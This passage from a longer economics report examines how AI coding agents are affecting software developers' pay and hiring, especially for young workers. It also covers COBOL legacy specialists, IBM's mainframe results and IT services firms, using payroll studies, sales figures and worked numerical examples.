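Programmers' pay has changed less than their hiring. The median US developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. The median for developers and software testers together rose 2.0% from a year earlier, to $134,040. The median for programmers rose 1.7%, to $100,390, and the median for all US workers rose 3.0%. In December 2025, advertised pay for software jobs was 2.1% higher than a year before, according to a quarterly report from Indeed Hiring Lab (2026).

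Median pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose five developers earn $80,000, $110,000, $135,000, $150,000 and $200,000. The median is $135,000. If the lowest-paid developer leaves and the company doesn't hire a replacement, the median rises to $142,500, although the others earn the same as before. A fall in junior hiring could raise the median in the same way. The official figures are also from May 2025, a year before the Bun port.

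### Young workers on the payroll

The best-known study of young workers, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then compares how employment changed in each group after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The main sample includes only companies with five years of continuous records, so that companies joining or leaving ADP don't distort the trend. When Stanford launched a monthly version in 2026, the sample had about 25,000 companies, which in November 2022 employed 4.6 million people whose occupations the researchers could identify.

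The economists summarize their August 2026 revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the whole economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations had fallen about 11% by June 2026, while employment in the other three fifths had grown about 10%:

    0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

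Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations, a gap that was up from 15% in July 2025. Almost half of the gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs, such as home health care, rather than from a fall in exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them, and base pay barely changed.

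Software developers follow the same pattern. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, updated in October 2026, reports large employment declines for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for everyone older. Batycka's *Software Developer Jobs Have Dropped 20% Since 2022* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index as showing that employment has fallen nearly 20% among the youngest developers since late 2022 and grown 6% to 12% among those aged 30 and over. Those figures probably come from an earlier version of the same payroll data, so they aren't independent confirmation.

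Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI competes mainly with knowledge that people can write down and learn from textbooks. Young workers have more of this knowledge than of the judgement that comes with practice. Their employment fell in occupations that depend on written knowledge, while experienced workers' employment grew in occupations that depend more on practice.

### Companies that adopt AI

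An occupation can be exposed to AI even if few employers use it. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, by Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), therefore looks at companies that had started to adopt it. They searched almost 200 million US job postings for "integrator" roles, whose holders would build generative AI into the company's work, and used a language model to check that each posting described one. By March 2025, 10,433 of about 281,000 companies had advertised such a role. These companies were 3.7% of the total but had about 16% of the jobs.

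Hosseini and Lichtinger used LinkedIn résumés to follow junior and senior staff at each company. In the latest version of their paper, from May 2026, junior employment at companies that adopted AI moved in line with other companies until the end of 2022, then fell about 9% behind over six quarters. Senior employment kept growing as before. They got much the same result when they compared juniors with seniors in the same company and quarter, which largely cancels out the effect of a company-wide hiring freeze.

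They also lined up the adopters by the date of their first integrator posting. Junior employment showed no unusual trend in the two years before that date, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was down 8% after two years. As in the payroll study, the main cause was slower hiring.

The early start is puzzling because in early 2023, language models could not have replaced many junior employees, and agents that could port a large program were years away. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that companies stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon, though they can't test this with their data. If employers expected too much of AI, some of the lost hiring could come back. The payroll study suggests a later start, since with its fullest set of controls, declines in occupations exposed to AI become statistically significant only in 2024. Its authors think other causes probably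 explain the earlier declines.

Neither study measures the effect on the total number of junior jobs. When an adopter hires fewer juniors, its competitors may hire some of the people it turned down, which would widen the gap in junior hiring between the companies without reducing the total. Hosseini and Lichtinger count a company as a non-adopter if its staff use AI without an official project, which probably makes the effect look smaller than it is.

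### Over-hiring, interest rates, taxes and offshoring

Young programmers might have had a bad few years even without AI. Software companies hired heavily when borrowing was cheap, and then interest rates rose sharply. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* shows that software was the only field it examined in which job postings more than doubled by 2022. By 2025 software postings were 34% below their 2020 level, a steeper drop than in banking, sales or marketing. A company that needs to save money can stop hiring graduates more easily than it can dismiss senior staff.

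Brynjolfsson and colleagues give two good reasons to doubt that the end of the pandemic boom and higher interest rates explain the decline. By November 2022, young workers in jobs exposed to AI had already lost their relative gains from the boom, so the later decline took them below where they started. The gap also kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), they accept that interest rates affect total employment but argue that they don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no evidence that junior employment at companies adopting AI is unusually sensitive to surprise changes in interest rates. They also compared companies within the same industry, which removes much of the effect of the technology sector's boom and bust.

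US tax rules gave software companies another reason to hire less. Until 2022, a company could deduct its developers' pay from its income in the year it paid them. From 2022, a 2017 law required companies to spread the deduction over five years for work in the US and fifteen for work abroad, with only a tenth of the US cost deductible in the first year. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on US developers could owe tax on $900,000, or $189,000 at the 21% corporate rate, despite having made no profit.

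Congress restored the immediate deduction for US work in July 2025. If the rule had been the main cause of the youth gap, the gap should have begun to close, but it grew from 15% to 19% over the following year. The payroll study also found a gap after excluding technology companies and all computer occupations, so a tax on software development is unlikely to explain the wider pattern, though it could explain part of what happened to developers. Restoring the deduction may also have contributed to the recovery in software job postings that Indeed's researchers associate with Claude Code.

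Offshoring is harder to rule out. If a US company gives its junior programming work to a team in India, its American junior jobs disappear much as they would if an agent did the work. Comparing juniors with seniors in the same company doesn't help, because a company may offshore only the junior jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that tasks AI can do became rarer in adopters' job advertisements for juniors but not for seniors. This fits both automation and offshoring, because well-defined tasks are also the easiest to send abroad. A convincing test would have to track the same employers' hiring in other countries.

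### Remote work

The strongest published criticism is that studies based only on exposure to AI may be measuring the effects of remote work. Lambert and Schindler (2026) point out in *The Broken Ladder* that the jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do at home. Rankings of occupations by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77, and software developers are near the top of both.

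Remote work could hurt beginners, who need more supervision and learn from the people around them. Lambert and Schindler cite research in which engineers who worked near their colleagues received 18.3% more feedback and wrote better code, with the largest gains for younger and newer staff.

Lambert and Schindler tested the idea on 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings from the US, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Taken separately, exposure to AI and suitability for remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025, when comparing occupations about as far apart as financial analysts and carpenters. When they included both measures at once, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Simply sorting occupations into more and less remote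 ones made the AI effect statistically insignificant.

The study also found that companies and regions that offered more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later had a smaller share of juniors among their hires than others with a similar mix of occupations. This is better evidence than a ranking of occupations because it measures actual hiring, although companies that chose remote work may have differed in other ways.

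Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study, told Fortune (2026) that its result "is robust to accounting for work from home". The payroll study measured the number of young people employed, while the other team measured juniors' share of new hires, so both could be right. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young people's employment fell most where people hand whole tasks to AI, a pattern that remote work wouldn't obviously produce. Rachitsky reports that remote work in technology is at a record low, yet the youth gap across the economy has kept widening. If remote work were the main cause, the gap might have started to shrink by now, unless companies are slow to rebuild their training.

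Software developers are near the top of both rankings, so comparing them with electricians or janitors can't separate the effect of AI from that of remote work. Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison of companies is more useful, and Lambert and Schindler say their criticism doesn't apply to studies that avoid occupation rankings. But the companies that adopted AI first may also have had the most remote staff, so this comparison could have the same problem.

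Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and part of it opened before AI was in wide use. It is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and estimates that allow for each company's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. They call their results descriptive patterns, not estimates of AI's effect. It seems safe to conclude that young developers are doing worse than older ones, and AI is probably part of the reason, but how much of the gap it explains is unknown.

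### Evidence from outside the United States

The recovery in software postings extends beyond the United States. Indeed Hiring Lab found that software's share of all postings had been rising since early 2025 in most of the large, developed economies it studied, but not in Germany or France. The gains were most consistent in English-speaking countries. A share can rise because other postings fell faster, so this is weaker evidence than a rise in the number of software jobs.

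Studies of employment in other countries have found mixed results. Lambert and Schindler summarize a British study by Teeselink (2025), which found that companies more exposed to AI reduced employment, mainly in junior positions. It relied on measures of exposure, so their criticism about confusion with remote work may apply to it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) asked Danish workers whether they used AI and linked the answers to official employment records. They found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Asking workers directly avoids that confusion, but the two years ended before coding agents were in wide use.

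### How to test the effect of porting

No source here records whether a programmer was porting an old system, maintaining it or writing something new. The effect of porting on jobs could also be too small to notice in national totals. Suppose porting makes up 2% of US developers' work, which is a guess, and agents halve that work without creating new demand. That would remove the equivalent of about 17,000 jobs, or 1% of the total. BLS's latest revision to its projection was four times as large.

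A study could adapt Hosseini and Lichtinger's method by replacing the date of a company's first AI job posting with the date it began to port a legacy system with agents. Public code repositories would reveal some of these dates, because a port changes a project's main language. Banks and government agencies would have to supply the rest from their own records. The researchers would compare these organizations with similar ones that had ported by hand and with others that had the same kind of system but hadn't started porting it. They would need data for at least two years before each port and several years after the cutover, since many of the savings come from needing fewer people to maintain the new system.

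The study would have to count hours as well as employees, and include contractors, which employ many US developers. If a bank pays a contractor to port its ledger software, the contractor hires people immediately, but the bank's payroll may not change until it needs fewer maintainers. A study of the bank alone would count the job losses and miss the hiring. The researchers should also record seniority and pay, in case owners replace several junior programmers with one expensive expert.

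The sample would have to be large. If the number of programmers at similar owners typically varies by 30% for unrelated reasons, and the researchers want to detect a 5% effect, a common rule of thumb gives:

    owners per group ≈ 16 × (30 / 5)² = 576

A sample of 576 agent-assisted ports of legacy systems would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Finding that many may not be possible yet, because companies had published so few finished cases by late 2026.

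Owners who choose to port may also be the ones already growing or cutting staff. A company that sells porting could avoid this problem by offering a large discount to a random half of the owners who ask for a quote. If more owners in that half went ahead than in the other half, researchers could measure how strongly demand responds to price and how many hours of work each additional port created. They would then know whether cheaper ports created more work for programmers than they removed, at least among owners who asked for a quote.

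## What is legacy-code expertise worth now?

A programmer who has maintained an old system for years can usually do what a newcomer can't: read and write its language, and explain why the system behaves as it does and which of its outputs must never change. Agents now do much of the reading and writing for a few dollars, although they still miss rules. They are less helpful in explaining the system's behavior, because many of the reasons for it were never in the code.

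An agent would find the 77 rule in the 1986 interest program within seconds. Suppose 6,000 accounts qualify and hold an average of $8,000, so the extra quarter of a percentage point costs the bank $120,000 a year. Removing the rule would break a contract if the bank promised its rival's customers that rate for life, but if the promise ran out in 2001, the bank has overpaid by about $3 million since then. The code is identical in both cases, but someone who worked on the takeover might be able to say which is true in one phone call.

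That phone call is valuable only once, because the bank can write the answer down, whereas programmers fluent in COBOL used to earn money on every repair.

### Which tasks are the hard ones?

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) offers a way to think about how automation affects pay in such jobs. It treats a job as a bundle of tasks that one person must be able to do. Experts can do all the tasks, but beginners can do only the simple ones, so the hardest task determines who can take the job.

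If a machine takes over the simple tasks in an occupation, the remaining work is more specialised and fewer people qualify for it, so pay can rise and employment tends to shrink. If the machine takes over the hard tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so pay tends to fall and employment can grow.

Autor and Thompson measured how much expertise occupations required over four decades. They found that automation raised wages and reduced employment where it removed inexpert tasks, and did the opposite where it removed expert ones. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over routine tasks in both jobs. For accounting clerks, those were the simpler tasks, and the job became more specialised. For inventory clerks, they were among the more skilled tasks, and much of what remained was moving and shelving stock.

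The same task can therefore be the easy part of one job and the hard part of another. Reading COBOL is the easy part for someone with twenty years on one bank's ledger, because a capable programmer could learn the language in months but not the history of the ledger. It is the hard part for a contractor whom the bank hired only for knowing COBOL, because a Java programmer can do the rest of the contractor's work, such as running tests and sorting mismatches.

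Suppose a bank has 50 programmers. Eight can read COBOL, and three of those eight also know why the ledger works as it does. Before AI coding agents, all eight were hard to replace. Now any of the 50 can ask an agent what a paragraph of COBOL does, but only the three who understand the ledger can tell whether a customer would notice a change in its output. The model predicts higher pay for those three and lower pay for the other five.

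The bank could also split the job, which the model doesn't allow for. A Java programmer with an agent could write the code and ask a veteran for two hours of advice a week. The veteran's hourly rate might double while their income fell. Autor and Thompson studied whole occupations over decades, so their averages may not hold for a small group of specialists over a few years.

Agents can partly replace both kinds of expertise. They still leave out conditions, as Claude did with Medicare's COBOL, so a person who can check an agent's account against the original is still useful. An agent can also recover some of the reasons behind the code if the bank lets it search old contracts, emails and change requests. For example, if a scanned letter from 1991 explained the 77 rule, the agent could find the reason there without asking a veteran.

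### What is known about the specialists

The Bureau of Labor Statistics groups COBOL programmers with other programmers or developers, so its median pay of $100,390 for programmers shows little about what COBOL skills are worth.

The rate of more than $100 an hour in the 2017 Reuters story would come to over $200,000 for a full working year, about twice that median. But emergency contractors rarely work a full year. At 1,000 hours, they would earn about as much as the median programmer, without paid holidays or an employer's pension. The rate is also nine years old and applied to experienced people called in to solve problems. There seem to be no reliable 2026 figures for COBOL contract rates or vacancies, so nobody can yet show whether agents have reduced either.

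Companies that sell modernization work often put the average age of COBOL programmers in the fifties. These figures deserve caution, because the companies benefit if owners of legacy systems believe their staff are about to retire. Similar figures were circulating in the early 2010s. If nobody had joined since then, the average would have risen by most of a year every year until retirements slowed it. Because the reported average has stayed similar, some younger people have probably been learning COBOL, many of them perhaps at outsourcing firms.

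Two public episodes are better evidence of a shortage, though neither is recent. In 2016, GAO reported that the US Social Security Administration had rehired retired employees to maintain its COBOL systems. In April 2020, when pandemic unemployment claims overwhelmed New Jersey's old computers, the governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL. An agent could now do much of what those volunteers would have done, but it couldn't as easily replace the Social Security retirees, who were wanted for their knowledge of the agency's own systems.

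### The year-2000 repairs

Demand for people who knew old code has surged once before. Many programs stored years as two digits to save space, so in January 2000 an account opened in 1998 would appear to be 00 − 98 = −98 years old. The programs' owners had to find and repair every such calculation by the end of 1999, and some brought programmers back from retirement to help. The US Department of Commerce estimated the cost to the country at around $100 billion.

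H-1B visas, which US companies use to hire skilled foreigners, many of them programmers, give a rough idea of the rise and fall. Congress raised the annual limit on new visas from 65,000 to 115,000 for fiscal year 1999, and later to 195,000 for 2001 to 2003. About 164,000 visas counted against the limit in 2001, and 79,000 in 2002. The limit returned to 65,000 in 2004.

The end of the date repairs was only one cause of that fall. The dot-com crash and a recession hit programmers at about the same time, and internet companies had driven much of the earlier hiring too, so the visa figures can't show how far demand for COBOL skills fell.

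Unlike the date repairs, ports have no common deadline, so owners can spread them over many years, and the peak in demand and pay should be lower and longer. A finished port also removes the COBOL, whereas the repairs left it running and owners still needed people to maintain it. If most owners complete their ports, demand could fall much further than it did after 2000.

The Year 2000 date repairs introduced many American companies to Indian IT firms, which later won other work from them. An individual contractor who knew only how to fix dates had less to offer the same clients in 2001.

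### IBM's shares and its mainframes

Investors reacted to Anthropic's COBOL post before anyone could measure its effect on specialists. IBM's shares fell 13.2% on 23 February 2026, their largest one-day drop since October 2000 (Reuters, *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000*, 2026). They closed at $223.35 (Gairola, *IBM Stock Is Trending After Crating 13%*, 2026). IBM has about 940 million shares, so it lost about $32 billion in market value, and Rosenbaum's figure of $40 billion looks too high.

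Anthropic's post can explain only part of IBM's losses in February. Vlastelica (2026), in *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization*, put the month's fall in the share price at 27%. Excluding the drop on the 23rd, the shares still lost about 16%.

By 7 July, IBM's shares were back above $306 and had more than recovered from the drop after the COBOL post. A week later they fell 25% in one day, after IBM warned that its second-quarter results would disappoint. SiliconANGLE's *IBM cuts outlook as software and mainframe weakness weighs on results* (2026) calls this the biggest one-day decline in a century and gives a price of $205.77 for 22 July. Moadel's *IBM Is Down 21% This Year* (2026) gives a price of $231.81 for 17 November. That was 4% above the close on the day of the post, but 10% below the price just before it.

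IBM's chief executive, Krishna (2026), wrote in *Arvind Krishna's Letter to IBM Investors* that clients had rushed to buy servers, storage and memory before expected price rises, and that several large deals had slipped. This explanation for IBM's July sales does not involve COBOL. Axios' *This "will rattle many"* (2026) describes a wider shift of spending from conventional software to AI tokens and data centers. AI may have hurt IBM's sales in July by drawing money from the same budgets, without replacing its mainframes.

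IBM's sales are better evidence than its share price of what owners have actually done. These are the changes from a year earlier:

| | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Z mainframes | up 51% | down 42% | down 20% |
| Transaction processing software | up 6% | down 8% | up 9% |
| Consulting | up 4% | flat | flat |

Most of the sharp drop in the top row after February probably reflects the timing of a product launch. IBM launched its z17 mainframe in the second quarter of 2025, and clients tend to buy soon after a launch. IBM (2026) was therefore comparing the first quarter of 2026 with a quiet period before the launch, while the second-quarter results were compared with the launch quarter. IBM's finance chief, James Kavanaugh, told analysts that z17 sales in its first five quarters were nearly 30% higher than the previous model's at the same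 stage.

Sales of transaction processing software, which runs work such as card payments on mainframes, depend less on new machines. They recovered in the third quarter, which is consistent with the missing deals having only been delayed. SiliconANGLE reports that about a third of the delayed business closed in the first few weeks of that quarter.

Kavanaugh also said, "We see no evidence of clients moving off the mainframe." IBM has an interest in saying this, but its figures are consistent with it. Krishna wrote that clients with 85% of installed mainframe capacity were keeping or increasing that capacity. This implies that clients with the other 15% were cutting back, though Krishna didn't explain why in the letter.

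A growing mainframe business doesn't rule out later departures, since a bank that is leaving its mainframe may need extra capacity to run the old and new systems in parallel. It also doesn't guarantee work for COBOL programmers, since IBM says clients are adding capacity for AI, analytics and Linux.

### Firms that sell programmers' time

If agents were already destroying the value of routine programming, the effect should be visible at the large IT services companies. They maintain and modernize other companies' software, much of it old, and traditionally charge by the hour.

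The five largest Indian IT firms added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees* (Das, 2026). The increase looks larger than it otherwise would because the largest firm, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), decided in 2025 to lay off nearly 20,000 people. The new jobs are at most 1.6% of the five firms' combined staff of more than a million. One analyst told Das that the hiring was not a revival and expected the year's total to be the lowest in the past decade.

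New graduates made up 60% to 65% of the net hiring, the reverse of what has happened to young developers in the United States. This would fit Autor and Thompson's model if agents had made the work easier for beginners. But Indian IT firms have always hired large numbers of graduates because graduates are cheap to employ, so the firms may only be returning to their usual practice. Das also reports that AI is reducing demand for routine roles and increasing demand for roles in AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity.

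From the second quarter of 2026 to the third, revenue rose 2.3% at HCLTech, 1.2% at Infosys and 0.5% at TCS after adjusting for exchange rates, and was flat at Wipro, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026). TCS reported annualized AI revenue of $3.1 billion, a little over 10% of its sales. Business Today's *AI revenue is surging at Indian IT firms* (2026) asks whether such revenue is new demand or is replacing older services. Since total sales are barely growing, a good part of it must be replacing older services or be existing work relabeled as AI.

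IBM's consulting arm has the same problem on a larger scale. AI accounts for about 30% of its revenue, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *IBM tops expectations as it struggles to bounce back*, but total consulting revenue was flat at $5.34 billion in the third quarter. If we guess that AI's share was 15% a year earlier, revenue from everything else fell by about a sixth. By contrast, Accenture's revenue rose 6.2% to $18.68 billion in its latest quarter, and its chief executive credited large projects, many of them driven by AI. Demand for help with big technical changes can evidently grow while agents improve, though Accenture's figure covers far more than legacy software.

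Clients seem to be asking for lower prices. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) lists AI-led pressure on prices and productivity among the reasons for weak demand, along with economic and political uncertainty. By November, one broker thought the pressure on prices was easing, according to EconoTimes' *TCS Reports $3.1 Billion Annualized AI Revenue, More Than 10% of Sales* (2026).

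Profit margins have held up at Indian IT firms. *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports operating margins of 24% at TCS, unchanged from the previous quarter, and 21% at Infosys. If agents were saving these firms a lot of labour and the firms were keeping the savings, margins should have risen. Clients may have received much of the benefit, or higher costs may have offset it.

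### From hours to fixed prices

Hourly billing gives a services firm a reason to dislike agents. Suppose a port takes 10,000 hours, the firm charges $50 an hour, and each hour costs it $30. Agents then halve the hours and add $20,000 in tokens:

| | Client pays | Staff and tokens | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, without agents | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Hourly, with agents | $250,000 | $170,000 | $80,000 |
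| Fixed price, with agents | $400,000 | $170,000 | $230,000 |
| Fixed price, but the port takes 13,000 hours | $400,000 | $410,000 | −$10,000 |

At a fixed price of $400,000, the client saves a fifth and the firm earns more than it did before agents. IBM appears to be moving in this direction. Kavanaugh says its consulting arm is shifting towards "services as software", in which IBM puts its productivity gains into reusable digital products. The change has hurt the arm's gross margin, which fell from 28.9% in the second quarter to 27.4% in the third. This is one company's description of its strategy, and there is little public data on how many porting contracts now have fixed prices.

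Fixed prices would change which experts a firm needs. Under a fixed price, the firm pays for surprises such as the 77 rule, as the last row of the table shows, instead of billing the client for the extra hours. It would then benefit from someone who can examine an old system before the contract is signed and estimate how much trouble it will cause. Knowing where ports go wrong could become more valuable to the firm than being able to write COBOL.

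### A last boom or an early fall

Two forecasts for legacy specialists are plausible, and they differ mainly in their assumptions about what system owners will do. In the optimistic one, cheaper translation leads owners to start ports they had put off, and every port needs people who know the old system. Many of those people are close to retirement, so those who stay can ask for higher pay until the last old system is replaced.

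Owners of legacy systems can afford to hire specialists. A specialist who charges $200 an hour costs $400,000 for a full year. By the IRS's estimate of what a delay could cost, a specialist whose knowledge brought the cutover forward by two days would save enough to cover that.

The pessimistic forecast could come true even if no one finishes a port, because a specialist's pay depends partly on what the owner would do without that person. Suppose a Java programmer with an agent costs $85 an hour and takes twice as long as a COBOL contractor to make a repair. The owner then has little reason to pay the contractor more than $170 an hour, and that limit falls as agents get faster. Agents could also make ports less urgent, because an owner whose ordinary programmers can repair COBOL with an agent may keep the program for another ten years.

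The table compares the two forecasts for an imaginary group of 1,000 specialists, assuming that 60% of their work is reading and writing old code, that agents take over 80% of that work within five years, and that 6% of the specialists leave each year without being replaced.

| | Now | In five years, if many owners port | In five years, if most owners wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work reading and writing old code | 600 | 120 | 120 |
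| Work that needs knowledge of the system | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| Specialists needed | 1,000 | 920 | 520 |
| Specialists left | 1,000 | 734 | 734 |

There is a shortage of about 190 people if many owners port, and a surplus of over 200 if most wait. Supply and demand balance when the work that needs knowledge of the system grows by a little over half. The real shares are unknown, but under almost any assumptions agents reduce the need for people who only know the language, and specialists stay scarce only if ports create enough other work.

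The totals also combine specialists who aren't interchangeable. Someone who knows one insurer's claims system can't easily explain another's. A veteran whose employer is about to start a port could therefore get a raise in the same year that a general COBOL contractor loses work. Such a mixed outcome seems more likely than either forecast coming true for everyone.

Even the veteran's position is temporary, because to port the software safely, the bank needs its experts to write down what they know, which makes them easier to replace. So they have good reason to withhold some of it unless the bank offers them a bonus for staying until the switch to the new system, or a job after it.
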